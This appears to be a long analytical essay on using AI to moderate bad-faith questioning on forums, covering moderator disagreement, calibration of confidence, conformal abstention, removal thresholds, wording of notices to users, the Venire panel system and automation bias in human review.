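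Judging a decision by whether the procedure was fair suits the question of how much persistence to tolerate. If the board adopted a limit openly and a moderator told the man about it before enforcing it, he has little to complain about, even if he would have preferred another limit. This standard works less well for the question of fact, because a careful moderator can hear him out, consult a colleague and still wrongly conclude that he was pretending. Researchers also can't use the fairness of a procedure to check an AI moderator's individual verdicts, so they still need one of the other definitions to measure its accuracy.

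### The ceiling on accuracy

When moderators disagree, no system can match all of them, and this puts a ceiling on its score. Suppose a large team is unanimous on 86 per cent of cases and splits 60 to 40 on the rest. The best possible system decides every unanimous case as the team would and takes the majority's side in every split case. It agrees with a randomly chosen moderator 94.4 per cent of the time:

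0.86 + (0.14 × 0.60) = 0.944

Another system is just as good on the unanimous cases but takes the minority's side in every split case:

0.86 + (0.14 × 0.40) = 0.916

The two systems give opposite answers in every contested case, but their scores differ by only 2.8 percentage points. A platform that looked only at overall accuracy might even prefer the second system if the first made a few more mistakes on spam.

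The more often moderators disagree, the less often an AI can match their individual decisions. On r/ChangeMyView, two moderators disagreed about roughly 14 per cent of the comments they both judged. If every disputed comment split the team 60 to 40, the team would be divided on about 29 per cent of comments. Even an AI that always sided with the majority would then match a randomly chosen moderator only about 88 per cent of the time.

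Human moderators don't reach the ceiling either. In the first example, a typical moderator differs from a randomly chosen colleague in 6.7 per cent of cases. The system that always gives the majority's decision differs from a randomly chosen moderator in only 5.6 per cent. If every such difference counts as a mistake, the system makes about 17 per cent fewer mistakes than the moderators. This advantage comes entirely from always matching the majority, as the system has no better insight into anyone's motives.

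### Meta's 13 per cent

Meta has made this kind of claim about its newer AI systems. In the statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, the company said that "on average" they made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content", and found 10 per cent more actual violations. Meta didn't define a mistake in the statement or explain how it ran the tests. It attributed the figures to "the latest tests", but The Decoder had reported the same two figures months earlier.

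Meta probably decided for itself what counted as a mistake, since it says that its own experts write the policies and design, train and evaluate the AI. heise listed reviewers' decisions on appeals among the models' training data. If such decisions also supplied the correct answers for the test, the AI had been trained on earlier decisions from the same source. If a panel of experts instead supplied the answers by majority vote, much of the AI's advantage could have come simply from siding with the majority.

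An average can also hide worse results in the cases that need the most judgment. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes in a large test, 800 in clear cases and 200 in contested ones. An AI that makes 600 mistakes in clear cases and 270 in contested ones makes 13 per cent fewer overall, but 35 per cent more in contested cases. That would fit the Meta employees' complaint that the systems miss nuance, but the 13 per cent figure would be equally consistent with a large improvement in contested cases.

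Meta could settle much of this by publishing its method. It would need to explain how it chose the posts, who decided the correct answers, and whether those people knew which decisions came from the AI. It would also need to report how often they disagreed with one another, separate results for the cases that divided them, and the original error rate, because 13 per cent fewer mistakes could mean a fall from 20 to 17.4 per cent of decisions, or from 2 to 1.74 per cent.

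### Is a consistent moderator a fairer one?

An AI moderator might treat everyone alike even if it is no more accurate than people. Koshy and colleagues designed their Venire system to reduce inconsistency among human moderators. They explain that people whose posts disappear while similar ones stay up may feel that moderators have singled them out, and that inconsistent decisions make it harder to learn what a community allows.

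A single model avoids some of this by applying one reading of a standard to everybody. Suppose 1,000 people on different boards post much the same series of questions, and 60 per cent of moderators would remove them. If human moderators decide, about 600 people have their questions removed. If one model follows the majority everywhere, all 1,000 do, including the 400 or so whose moderators would have seen nothing wrong. A poster can no longer move to a board where the moderators think differently. On Meta's platforms, one reading could reach nearly everyone. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, notes Meta's claim that its models could work in 98 per cent of the languages people speak online.

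The model's reading may also be a result of chance in training. Gomez and colleagues trained 40 new versions of the most accurate of eight popular toxicity classifiers. They used the same data each time and changed only the random seed, which determines some of the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the original. On 34 per cent of the test texts, at least two of these versions gave opposite verdicts. For another classifier, with 16 versions, the figure was 24 per cent.

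The versions disagreed more often about texts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed about some on which the annotators were unanimous. Their consistency also varied by subject. Versions of the first classifier disagreed about 35 per cent of texts attacking LGBTQ people, compared with about 30 per cent of those attacking women or men.

Gomez and colleagues overstate the disagreement when they compare it to a judge who flips a coin in 34 per cent of cases. A text counts towards that 34 per cent if even one of the 35 versions differs from the rest, so adding more versions could only raise the figure. Two versions picked at random disagreed on just 8.3 per cent of texts. When the versions conflicted, the average split was closer to 30 against 5 than to an even one.

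The classifiers were also small and weak by current standards. On one of the four main test sets, which its creators designed to be difficult, the original was right only 58 per cent of the time. The experiment can't show how often today's language models would conflict. But a platform that uses one still has to choose a version and word the instructions, and it could count how many verdicts change when it varies those choices. Even with those choices fixed, a model may give different answers to the same question. Where possible, Alipour and colleagues used settings that limit this variation, but GPT-5 Mini didn't offer them.

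Human decisions are arbitrary too. Whether the man keeps his sixth reply may depend on which volunteer opens the queue first, and he has no more control over that than over a random seed. Gomez and colleagues would still distinguish human from AI arbitrariness, because they object to conflicts that come from chance but accept those that come from clear, explainable differences in how people decide. This distinction is too generous to human moderators, some of whose disagreements come from haste or misclicks. It is also little comfort to someone who never hears the moderator's reasons.

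A volunteer's odd reading of "good faith" affects only the reports she happens to open, while a model's affects every case it decides. The model's errors therefore do more damage while they last, but they are easier to find and correct. The nutrition board could run a few dozen old threads through the model to see how it treats persistent questioners, then change its instructions for all future cases. The board would first have to decide which reading it wanted, because its five volunteers are split three to two.

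## How should an AI moderator express uncertainty?

Suppose the nutrition board's AI moderator reads the salt thread and recommends "remove, 60 per cent". The figure could mean the chance that the man is only pretending to want evidence, the chance that his conduct falls under the board's rule, or the share of the team that would remove his sixth reply.

The first is a factual question that more evidence could help answer. The second also depends on the standard, which the board has to settle for itself. The third is about the team, and the board can answer it by asking its moderators.

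An AI moderator can have good reason to be confident about one of these and almost none to be confident about another. It might correctly predict a unanimous vote to remove the reply even though, on the invented figures used earlier, only about 21 per cent of threads like this one come from sealioners. If it then reported 100 per cent confidence, it would be right about the vote, but the figure would badly mislead anyone who took it as the chance that the man is a sealioner.

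### Sixty per cent of the team, or a 60 per cent chance?

Even when a figure of 60 per cent clearly refers to the team, it can be ambiguous. It could mean that there is a 60 per cent chance that every moderator would remove the reply and a 40 per cent chance that every moderator would keep it, or that it is almost certain that 60 per cent of them would remove it and the rest would keep it.

If the volunteer moderators all agree on a case but the AI moderator can't tell which way, it probably lacks something they know, such as an earlier warning to the same user. Any one of them can settle the case. If they are split, a single volunteer's verdict depends mostly on who happens to review the case, so the board needs several votes or a discussion of what the rule means.

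The disagreement score, D, separates the two situations. It is the chance that two moderators picked at random would decide a case differently. If the removal share is m, the chance that one moderator would remove the post and the next would keep it is m(1 − m). The chance of the opposite order is the same, so for a large team:

D = 2m(1 − m)

With m = 0.6, D = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. In a team of only five, split three to two, six of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the figure is 0.60.

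When the moderators are unanimous, D, the measure of disagreement, is zero whichever way they would vote. Putting the AI moderator's 60 per cent into the formula would still give 0.48 instead of zero. An AI moderator therefore needs to estimate disagreement separately from the likely verdict. Koshy and colleagues, whose Venire system predicts each moderator's vote, cite a proof by Raghu and colleagues that predicting disagreement directly is more accurate than calculating it from a classifier's probability.

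D hardly distinguishes a 60:40 split from an even one, for which it is 0.50. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) rejected another common measure, entropy, because it gives very similar values for the most divisive comments. They used a measure based on the distance from an even split, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives 0.8 for a 60:40 split and 1 for an even one. A board that wants to rank its most divisive cases might prefer that measure, but D has a plain meaning and is easier to explain to a volunteer.

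### Checking the figures against what happened

Probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches outcomes. Of the cases given a 70 per cent probability, about 70 per cent should turn out as predicted. In this invented example, an AI moderator has estimated the chance that moderators would remove each of 1,000 reported posts.

| Estimated chance of removal | Posts | Posts removed | Share removed | Gap in percentage points |
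|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 60 | 15% | 5 |
| 50% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 10 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0 |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 |

The estimates are accurate at 70 per cent and much too high at 90 per cent. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between the estimates and the actual rates, weighting each group by its number of posts. Here it is 7 percentage points, or 0.07.

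Good calibration alone isn't enough. Moderators removed 430 of the 1,000 posts, so a system that gave every post a 43 per cent chance of removal would have no calibration error, but it would be useless for telling one post from another.

The table also assumes that each post has one correct outcome. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that calibration scores can mislead when people disagree about the answer. The paper used data in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, and scored an imaginary system whose probabilities exactly matched how those people had voted. That system's calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model.

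The perfect system did badly because the researchers followed the usual practice of counting the majority's answer as correct. On an item that splits people 60 to 40, the system gives the majority's answer a probability of 60 per cent. Because that answer counts as right every time, the system looks far too cautious and could improve its score only by claiming to be certain. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse case, in which a model gives the majority's answer a probability of 100 per cent and scores perfectly, although its answer doesn't show that 40 per cent of people disagree.

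Adjusting a model's confidence to fit majority labels can make it reflect the full range of opinion less accurately. One common method, temperature scaling, uses a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested it on artificial data that included a group of items on which opinion was split 70:30. Fitting the number to majority labels cut the error against those labels from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but raised the error against the full range of opinion from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent.

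An AI moderator can predict the share of moderators who would remove a post, instead of predicting the verdict. A prediction of 60 per cent is right when 60 per cent of moderators would remove the post, so nobody has to decide which side is correct. Existing models may need only an adjustment to do this. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), researchers took a model that had learned the severity of cyberbullying from majority labels and adjusted its output to match how annotators had voted. Its error on a standard measure, the Brier score, fell from 0.294 to about 0.14. The best adjustment that used only majority labels lowered it to 0.164.

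The removal share is hard to check for a single post with only a few votes. If 60 per cent of a large team would remove a post, a majority of five members picked at random would still vote to keep it about 32 per cent of the time. But the board could take 100 posts with a predicted removal share of 60 per cent, ask one randomly chosen moderator about each, and see whether about 60 say "remove". Tao and colleagues found that correcting a model's confidence with one opinion per item worked as well as using the full set of opinions.

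However, asking one moderator about each post can't distinguish between the two meanings of 60 per cent. Across 100 posts, about 60 moderators would say "remove" whether the team was split 60:40 on every post or was unanimous for removal on 60 posts and unanimous against it on 40. To tell these cases apart, the board has to ask two moderators about each post. No pairs will disagree if the team is always unanimous, but about 48 of the 100 pairs will if it is split 60:40 on every post.

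These checks all concern the team's decisions. To check a claim that the man is 70 per cent likely to be pretending, the board would need many similar cases in which it later learned whether the person was pretending, and it will rarely have them. An AI moderator should therefore avoid giving a precise probability that someone is insincere, even when it can give a well-tested estimate of the share of the team that would remove the post.

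### Getting an estimate from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and calculates a probability for each. An operator with access to these probabilities can compare those for "remove" and "keep" at the point where the model gives its verdict. Software usually supplies the probabilities as logarithms. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes converting them back and subtracting the result from 1 to get an uncertainty score for each word. These figures can mislead if the model first writes a paragraph in favour of removal, because "remove" is then almost bound to follow.

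The operator can also ask the model how confident it is. *I-CALM* (2026) preferred this method for factual questions because it doesn't require token probabilities, which can be distorted by an answer's length and phrasing. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence.

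Expressing confidence in words is no safer than expressing it in numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) matched phrases in GPT-4o's answers to science questions with average probabilities. "Pretty sure" corresponded to 1.00, "I think" to 0.71 and "almost certain" to only 0.68. A volunteer who read "almost certain" in a recommendation would probably assume a much higher probability.

A third approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count the answers. Ni and colleagues compared ten repeated answers with a direct request for the share of people who would apply a label, using tasks on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. In 95 per cent of 120 comparisons, the direct request was better at identifying which items divided people. In the repeated version, the researchers asked each time for the most likely human label, so a model that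 correctly expects a 60:40 majority for removal can answer "remove" all ten times and appear certain.

Operators can also compare several models' decisions, or one model's decisions on different versions of a post. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a system that compares its decisions on a text in plain English and in a mixture of languages, and sends the case for review if they differ. This reveals when the system is unstable, but if every version gets the same verdict, it can't reveal that a moderation team is divided over the post. Comparing models has a limit too, because models with similar training may share blind spots.

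Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to trust a model's confidence as a guide to human disagreement. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' confidence with the spread of five people's politeness ratings for 498 requests. No correlation was stronger than 0.14. The only statistically significant ones were positive, meaning those models were slightly more confident where people disagreed more.

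Yadav (2026) reports the largest of these tests in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*. Yadav ran a cheap commercial model, anonymised as "System One", that returns probabilities instead of text on 142,658 comments from news sites, each with a record of how many people had called it toxic. The model's confidence had almost no relationship to how much those people disagreed. On an ordinary mix of comments, when the model put the chance of toxicity at 97 per cent, only 49 per cent of people on average had called the comment toxic.

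Yadav also tested 14 leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Their calibration errors ranged from about 0.05 to 0.19, but the test used only 56 comments, too few to rank the models. The best results show that good calibration on toxicity is possible, but a model may not do as well on bad faith, where much of the evidence may be missing from the text.

System One was better at identifying divisive comments when the question was split up. Yadav asked it separately whether each comment was an insult, a threat, obscene and so on, and counted the borderline answers. This count picked out the most divisive quarter of comments with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the model's own confidence (0.50 is chance). But borderline answers about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person were almost useless, with an AUC of 0.52. The method also failed on a different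 collection of hate speech. A board that tried it for bad faith would have to find out which questions divide its own moderators, perhaps "Did he take up her answer?" or "Had she asked him to stop?"

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Ni and colleagues compared models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, with related models that lacked this training. The reasoning models were worse at predicting the split on the most divisive items. In a small sample of their explanations, most relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. Asking the other models to think step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself may not be the problem. The models tested were from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

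Human votes were still useful for predicting disagreement. On one hate speech dataset, the predictions of a small model trained on thousands of human votes had a correlation of 0.55 with actual disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. A forum can build up the same kind of data by keeping each moderator's vote, not just the final decision.

### Declining to decide

An AI moderator can abstain, which means referring a case to people instead of deciding it. In the simplest version, the board sets a minimum confidence, such as 80 per cent, based on what worked on past cases, and the moderator abstains when its confidence is lower. The same minimum isn't guaranteed to work on new cases.

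Conformal prediction offers a limited guarantee. Suppose the board has 99 past cases that moderators have decided. For each case, it records the probability the model gave to the moderators' decision. It then takes the tenth-lowest of these probabilities, say 0.30, as its cut-off.

For a new post, the system keeps every verdict with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives removal 0.65 and approval 0.35, the system keeps both verdicts and refers the case. If the model gives removal 0.80 and approval 0.20, the system keeps only removal and removes the post. A new case from the same mix is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of 100, so the verdicts kept will include the correct one in at least 90 per cent of cases. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will refer more cases.

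The 90 per cent applies to all cases, including those the system refers. A referred case never counts as a miss, because neither verdict has been ruled out and one of them must be correct. If the system refers 500 of 1,000 cases, all 100 permitted misses can fall among the 500 it decides, so one in five of its automatic decisions could be wrong.

The guarantee also depends on what the board counts as correct. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) studied diagnoses of skin conditions, on which dermatologists often disagree. They set the system to include the majority's diagnosis 72 per cent of the time. It fell short of that target by 10 per cent on average when measured against the full range of expert opinion. They closed the gap by drawing labels at random from the experts' opinions when setting the cut-off. A forum could do the same with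 moderators' votes.

The guarantee also doesn't protect each person. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients but never for those under 25, in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. On a forum, the predictions might fail for newcomers or people writing in a second language. Earlier work had proved that no useful method can promise the same accuracy for every individual without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues showed that even promising 95 per cent accuracy for every possible group that makes up a tenth of the population is about as demanding as promising 99.5 per cent overall. A moderation system held to that standard would probably refer nearly everything. A more realistic aim is to choose a few groups in advance, such as newcomers, and check the results for each.

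The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases stop resembling old ones. Sealioners who learn what gets through will change how they write, and the board may change how it interprets the rule.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues applied conformal prediction to toxic comments. Their system refers a comment to a moderator if it can't rule out either "toxic" or "not toxic", or if the predicted disagreement among annotators exceeds a limit that moderators choose. The verdicts it didn't rule out included the correct one about 90 per cent of the time, as intended. But with the standard method, the model would have been wrong about only some 41 per cent of the comments it referred because it couldn't rule out either verdict. Reviewing the rest took up moderators' time without correcting a mistake, though some may have been comments that a person ought to judge anyway.

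### How sure is sure enough?

The probability at which an AI moderator should remove a post depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let p be the chance that the post breaks the rule. Removing it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and leaving it up is a mistake with probability p. Removal has the lower expected cost when:

p × cost of leaving up a violation > (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful removal

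Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > cost of a wrongful removal / (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of leaving up a violation)

If the board considers a wrongful removal three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 per cent. In Yadav's main example, a missed violation is five times as bad as a wrongful removal, so the threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

In the invented figures for the salt thread, the chance that the man was a sealioner was 21 per cent based on the thread alone, and 68 per cent once the moderator knew he had asked four other members the same question. His reply stays up in both cases with a threshold of 75 per cent, but comes down in both with Yadav's weights for wrongly removing or keeping a reply. The AI moderator can't work out the right weights from the data, because they depend on how much the board values the woman's peace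 against the man's freedom to ask.

An AI moderator can also refer a post to a volunteer instead of removing it or leaving it up. If leaving up a violation counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful removal as 3 and a volunteer's review as 0.5, referral has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability of a violation, is between 50 and about 83 per cent. This assumes that the volunteer judges correctly. The 68 per cent case would then go to a volunteer.

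The threshold works only if the probabilities it is applied to are accurate. When System One gave a probability of 97 per cent, about half of people agreed, so a similar system with a 75 per cent threshold would remove many comments that half the population finds acceptable.

Using the removal share as p also changes what the threshold means. As Yadav points out, an even split among raters means that people disagree, not that the action has a 50 per cent chance of being objectively wrong. A threshold of 75 per cent then works as a voting rule, under which the AI moderator removes a post only if three-quarters of the team would. Some boards may want this rule for bad faith, since it protects members from accusations that a large minority of moderators would reject.

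The cases that divide people most can differ from those where automated decisions have the highest expected cost. With the board's costs, leaving up a post with a 50 per cent chance of breaking the rule has an expected cost of 0.5. For a post at 75 per cent, either action has an expected cost of 0.75. A board should therefore start with posts near 75 per cent if it wants to reduce the expected cost of mistakes, and with posts near an even split if it wants to debate its standards. In Yadav's main test, referring the comments on which System One's separate answers were most borderline reduced costs no more than referring comments at random, although this signal was the best at finding disagreement.

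### What to tell the user

Suppose the board acts on its three-to-two vote and has the AI moderator write to the man. It could send this:

> We removed your comment because you are arguing in bad faith. Confidence: 87 per cent.

He can't tell what the 87 per cent measures. Besides describing his conduct instead of his motives, a better notice would say what remains in doubt and tell him what could change the decision:

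> We removed your last reply to this member. You asked her for evidence again after she had linked to a trial and said she would rather end the discussion. Our moderators were divided on whether this breaks our rule on good faith, and we have not concluded that you were insincere. A moderator will look again if you tell us that you couldn't open the link or wanted to know something it doesn't cover.

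The longer notice separates the facts, the standard and the team's vote. It also asks for the missing information most likely to matter, which the man has. But any uncertainty it expresses must be real. If all five volunteers had voted for removal, "our moderators were divided" would be a polite lie, and if a model added such phrases to every notice, they would soon become meaningless.

A sealioner will reply that he couldn't open the link. The board can remove that excuse by sending him a free copy. He may also ask why the board removed his reply if its own moderators couldn't agree, which is harder to answer. A board that finds this embarrassing may need a higher threshold or a milder response, such as asking him to stop addressing the woman directly.

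Research on how people react to moderation is only indirectly relevant to these notices. In a Cornell University experiment, reported in Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, nearly 400 people used a simulated social network. They saw a comment that was either clearly or ambiguously harassing, and were told that other users, an AI or an unnamed source had moderated it. They trusted the AI's decision less than the others only when the comment was ambiguous. Notices about bad faith will nearly always concern ambiguous comments, so users will probably be most sceptical of an AI moderator in these cases.

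*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users were more likely to keep posting without further violations after a message from a bot than after one from a named moderator or a shared team account. Messages from team accounts were the most strongly associated with users posting much less. Fuller explanations and direct personal address were associated with less resistance in routine cases, but could backfire for serious violations.

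These patterns come from existing records, and bots probably handle more of the simple violations, which people find easier to correct. Only 33 of the 480 tested combinations of wording and circumstance remained significant after statistical correction. The study is still a reason for a board to test the longer notice before assuming that more explanation is always better.

Moderators reading an AI's recommendation need different information than users do. A number can be useful to them if the AI explains what it measures, as in "about 60 per cent of the team would remove this; I have not seen his posts in other threads". Experiments summarised in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) suggest that admitting uncertainty helps, since people relied less on a chatbot's mistakes when they read "I'm not sure, but..." before its answer. A long justification may do the opposite, since research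 cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer whether or not it was right.

Volunteers may not infer that an AI moderator was surer of the cases it decided than of those it referred. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) didn't see an AI's definite answers as more confident when it had declined to answer other questions. Each recommendation therefore needs its own confidence estimate.

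These experiments mostly involved people asking a chatbot for information, not people whose comments had just been removed. Someone accused of trolling may take an admission of doubt as honesty or as an invitation to argue. A platform could test this by sending each version of the notice to a random half of affected users, then comparing how many reply with information that changes the decision and how many repeat the conduct.

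## Which cases should people decide, and does their review help?

Referring a doubtful case to a volunteer makes sense only if she is likely to decide it better than the AI moderator would have. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a common division of labour in which language models decide the easy cases and people decide the hard ones, including those with ambiguous intent, with the help of reasons the model provides. This works only if something picks out the hard cases and the reviewers form their own judgment after reading the model's reasons.

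### A vote among moderators

Koshy and colleagues designed Venire to find the cases on which a Reddit team would disagree and put them to a vote. It works on top of the ordinary mod queue. If the nutrition board used it, a model trained on the board's past decisions would predict how each of the five volunteers would vote on the sixth reply. The model treats a moderator's identity as an extra word in front of the comment, so it can learn that one volunteer is stricter than another. It then calculates the likely majority and the disagreement score, D, from these predictions.

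Venire recommends a panel if the model predicts that fewer than 70 per cent of the team would agree on a decision. The volunteer who opened the case can accept or ignore this recommendation, and she can also start a panel when Venire hasn't recommended one. If she tries to decide alone, a pop-up may prompt her to reconsider because the model predicts a split or predicts that at least 80 per cent of her colleagues would disagree with her.

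A case under panel review stays in the queue until a set number of moderators, say three, have voted, and the majority decides. Anyone on the team can vote, but nobody can see the others' votes before casting their own.

Koshy and colleagues showed early designs to eight moderators. Five preferred binding votes, and one preferred that moderators leave suggestions for whoever made the final decision. Two doubted that moderators would recognise which of their own decisions needed a second opinion, which is a reason to have software prompt them. Others worried about time. One said that a post no longer matters if an answer takes three days. Another, who had a full-time job and a child, doubted that consensus was always worth the effort.

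### How well Venire chose cases

The first test used the same 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people, that Gordon and colleagues had used for jury learning. Koshy and colleagues simulated moderation on comments the model hadn't trained on. One of the five raters, picked at random, acted as the first moderator. If a comment went to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. Consistency was how often the final decision matched the majority of all five raters. Sending just over 30 per cent of comments to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them.

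The second test was more like real moderation. Crowdworkers judged whether comments from r/ChangeMyView's moderation log broke its rule against rudeness. The researchers trained the model on about 3,300 comments with one decision each, as in most real logs, and tested it on 200 comments, each judged by ten people. This time, panels had to review about 60 per cent of comments for decisions to be nearly as consistent as if panels had reviewed them all.

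The model correctly predicted whether a comment would divide people 62 per cent of the time. The crowdworkers did equally well, although they earned a small bonus for each correct prediction. But the paper's other accuracy figures imply that only about 39 per cent of the comments were divisive, so always predicting agreement would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The model was somewhat better at ranking comments by how divisive they were, with an AUC of 0.63, where 0.50 is chance.

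Koshy and colleagues chose the rudeness rule partly because people can apply it without reading much of the thread. When the comment was a reply, the model also received the parent comment but none of the earlier discussion. In the salt thread, that limit would leave out most of the man's requests and probably the woman's link to the trial. Nobody has yet tested whether Venire can predict disagreement about bad faith.

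### Why the most divisive cases gain little

In the toxicity test, sending the comments with the highest predicted D to panels barely improved consistency, although one might expect panels to help most when a team is most divided.

The nutrition board's volunteers, for example, favour keeping the sixth reply by three to two. One volunteer picked at random will give the majority's verdict 60 per cent of the time, and a random panel of three will give it 70 per cent of the time. If the split were four to one, a single volunteer would give the majority's verdict 80 per cent of the time, and a panel of three would always give it, because the lone dissenter can't outvote two colleagues. Using a panel therefore raises the chance of getting the majority's verdict by 10 percentage points in the more divisive case and by 20 in the less divisive one.

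The most successful rule sent a comment to a panel when the first moderator's decision differed from the predicted majority. When five moderators would split four to one, a panel changes the outcome only if the dissenter opens the report first, which happens one time in five. This rule was also the best at finding disagreements, though by a smaller margin.

A platform that wants AI to decide first can't use this rule. The rule compares a person's decision with the model's prediction of the majority's decision, and if an AI moderator follows that prediction, its decisions will never differ from it. The platform would have to refer cases on some other basis or let a person decide first.

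The rule can also work against a moderator who knows more than her colleagues. Suppose four volunteers would remove the man's reply, but the fifth has learned that he couldn't open the link. If she approves the reply, Venire will recommend a panel, and if she agrees to one, her colleagues may outvote her. She could attach a note about the link to the case in Venire, but the others would have to read it before voting.

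### Do the reviewers stay independent?

Panel members can't copy one another's votes because the votes are hidden, but they can all see the same chart of how the model expects the team to vote. Koshy and colleagues had six moderators use Venire for about 20 minutes each, thinking aloud as they judged real comments as if they were new to r/ChangeMyView. Three said the predictions didn't sway their view of a comment. Five said the predictions affected whether they started a panel, and four treated agreement with the model as a reason not to start one. Two tried to make up their minds before looking at the predictions.

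One moderator described a riskier approach, saying that when they were unsure about a comment but the model's prediction seemed certain, they "would probably just go with what the model predicts". If all three members of a panel do this, their votes only repeat the model's prediction. In this study, the model matched the community's actual decisions 75 per cent of the time, so a panel that always copied it would do the same. If three people each matched those decisions 75 per cent of the time but made independent errors, their majority vote would match about 84 per cent of the time.

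Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that the moderators were describing their own thinking and may have been biased without realising it. They recommend using the predictions only to anticipate what colleagues will do, since the model has the same information as the moderator. This reasoning would no longer hold if an AI moderator had found the man's four similar threads elsewhere on the board. But the AI could then show the volunteers those threads without its verdict.

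### When the AI's advice is wrong

Many laws assume that a person who checks an algorithm's output will catch its mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concluded that most research gives little reason to expect any of these to work. People tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias), and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the result worse. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

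Green also objects that human oversight shifts the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A volunteer who approves an AI's removals could likewise be blamed for the mistakes of a system she didn't choose.

Part of Green's argument is that governments usually adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials do, so officials have to check something that outperforms them. This applies less well to bad faith, because nobody has shown that AI moderators judge it better than people do, and a volunteer can ask the man whether he was able to open the link. The volunteer could still defer to the AI out of habit or fatigue.

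An experiment on reporting illegal posts shows how much it matters how AI advice is presented. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany match posts to provisions of German criminal law. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI help. The researchers planted errors in half of the advice. The table shows the share of participants in the two AI groups who chose the correct provision.

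| What participants saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. If we ignore that uncertainty, these figures mean that a single suggestion gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86 per cent of the time. The language models that Alipour and colleagues tested on disputed Reddit comments were far less accurate than that.

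Reading the arguments took longer, with a median of 3.9 minutes against 3.4 when the AI was right. It also didn't improve the reasons participants wrote or make them less likely to choose severe penalties. The participants were ordinary users answering legal questions that had a correct answer, so the result may not fully apply to moderators judging sincerity. But the nutrition board could easily adopt the format. The AI moderator would point out that the woman had asked to stop and the man never addressed her answer, and also that he had said he couldn't tell who took part in the trial.

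When an AI refers the cases it is unsure about to people, its advice on those cases is especially likely to be wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examined fact-checking cases in which the model's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. When the model was wrong, people who saw its judgment, evidence and reasoning did worse than people who had no help. Showing moderators a language model's explanations in hard cases could therefore make them less likely to correct its mistakes.

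The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. If a volunteer can accept a removal with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, she will probably let more mistakes through.

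Experienced moderators may resist bad advice better than the people in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answers. Volunteer moderators who care about their boards are more like the experts, at least when they aren't tired.

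AI advice can also reduce people's existing biases. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged real disputes between customers and merchants. Like judgments of bad faith, these decisions depend on whom one believes. Participants without advice showed five biases in favour of the more powerful side. Suggestions labelled as coming from AI reduced most of these biases but strengthened or introduced others. The researchers had based the suggestions on real moderators' judgments, so the experiment shows the effect of good advice under an AI label.

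One promising remedy in Green's review is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. Venire could do this by showing its predictions only after a moderator has voted. The prompt to start a panel could then appear without revealing which decision the model predicts.

### What a flag does to a decision

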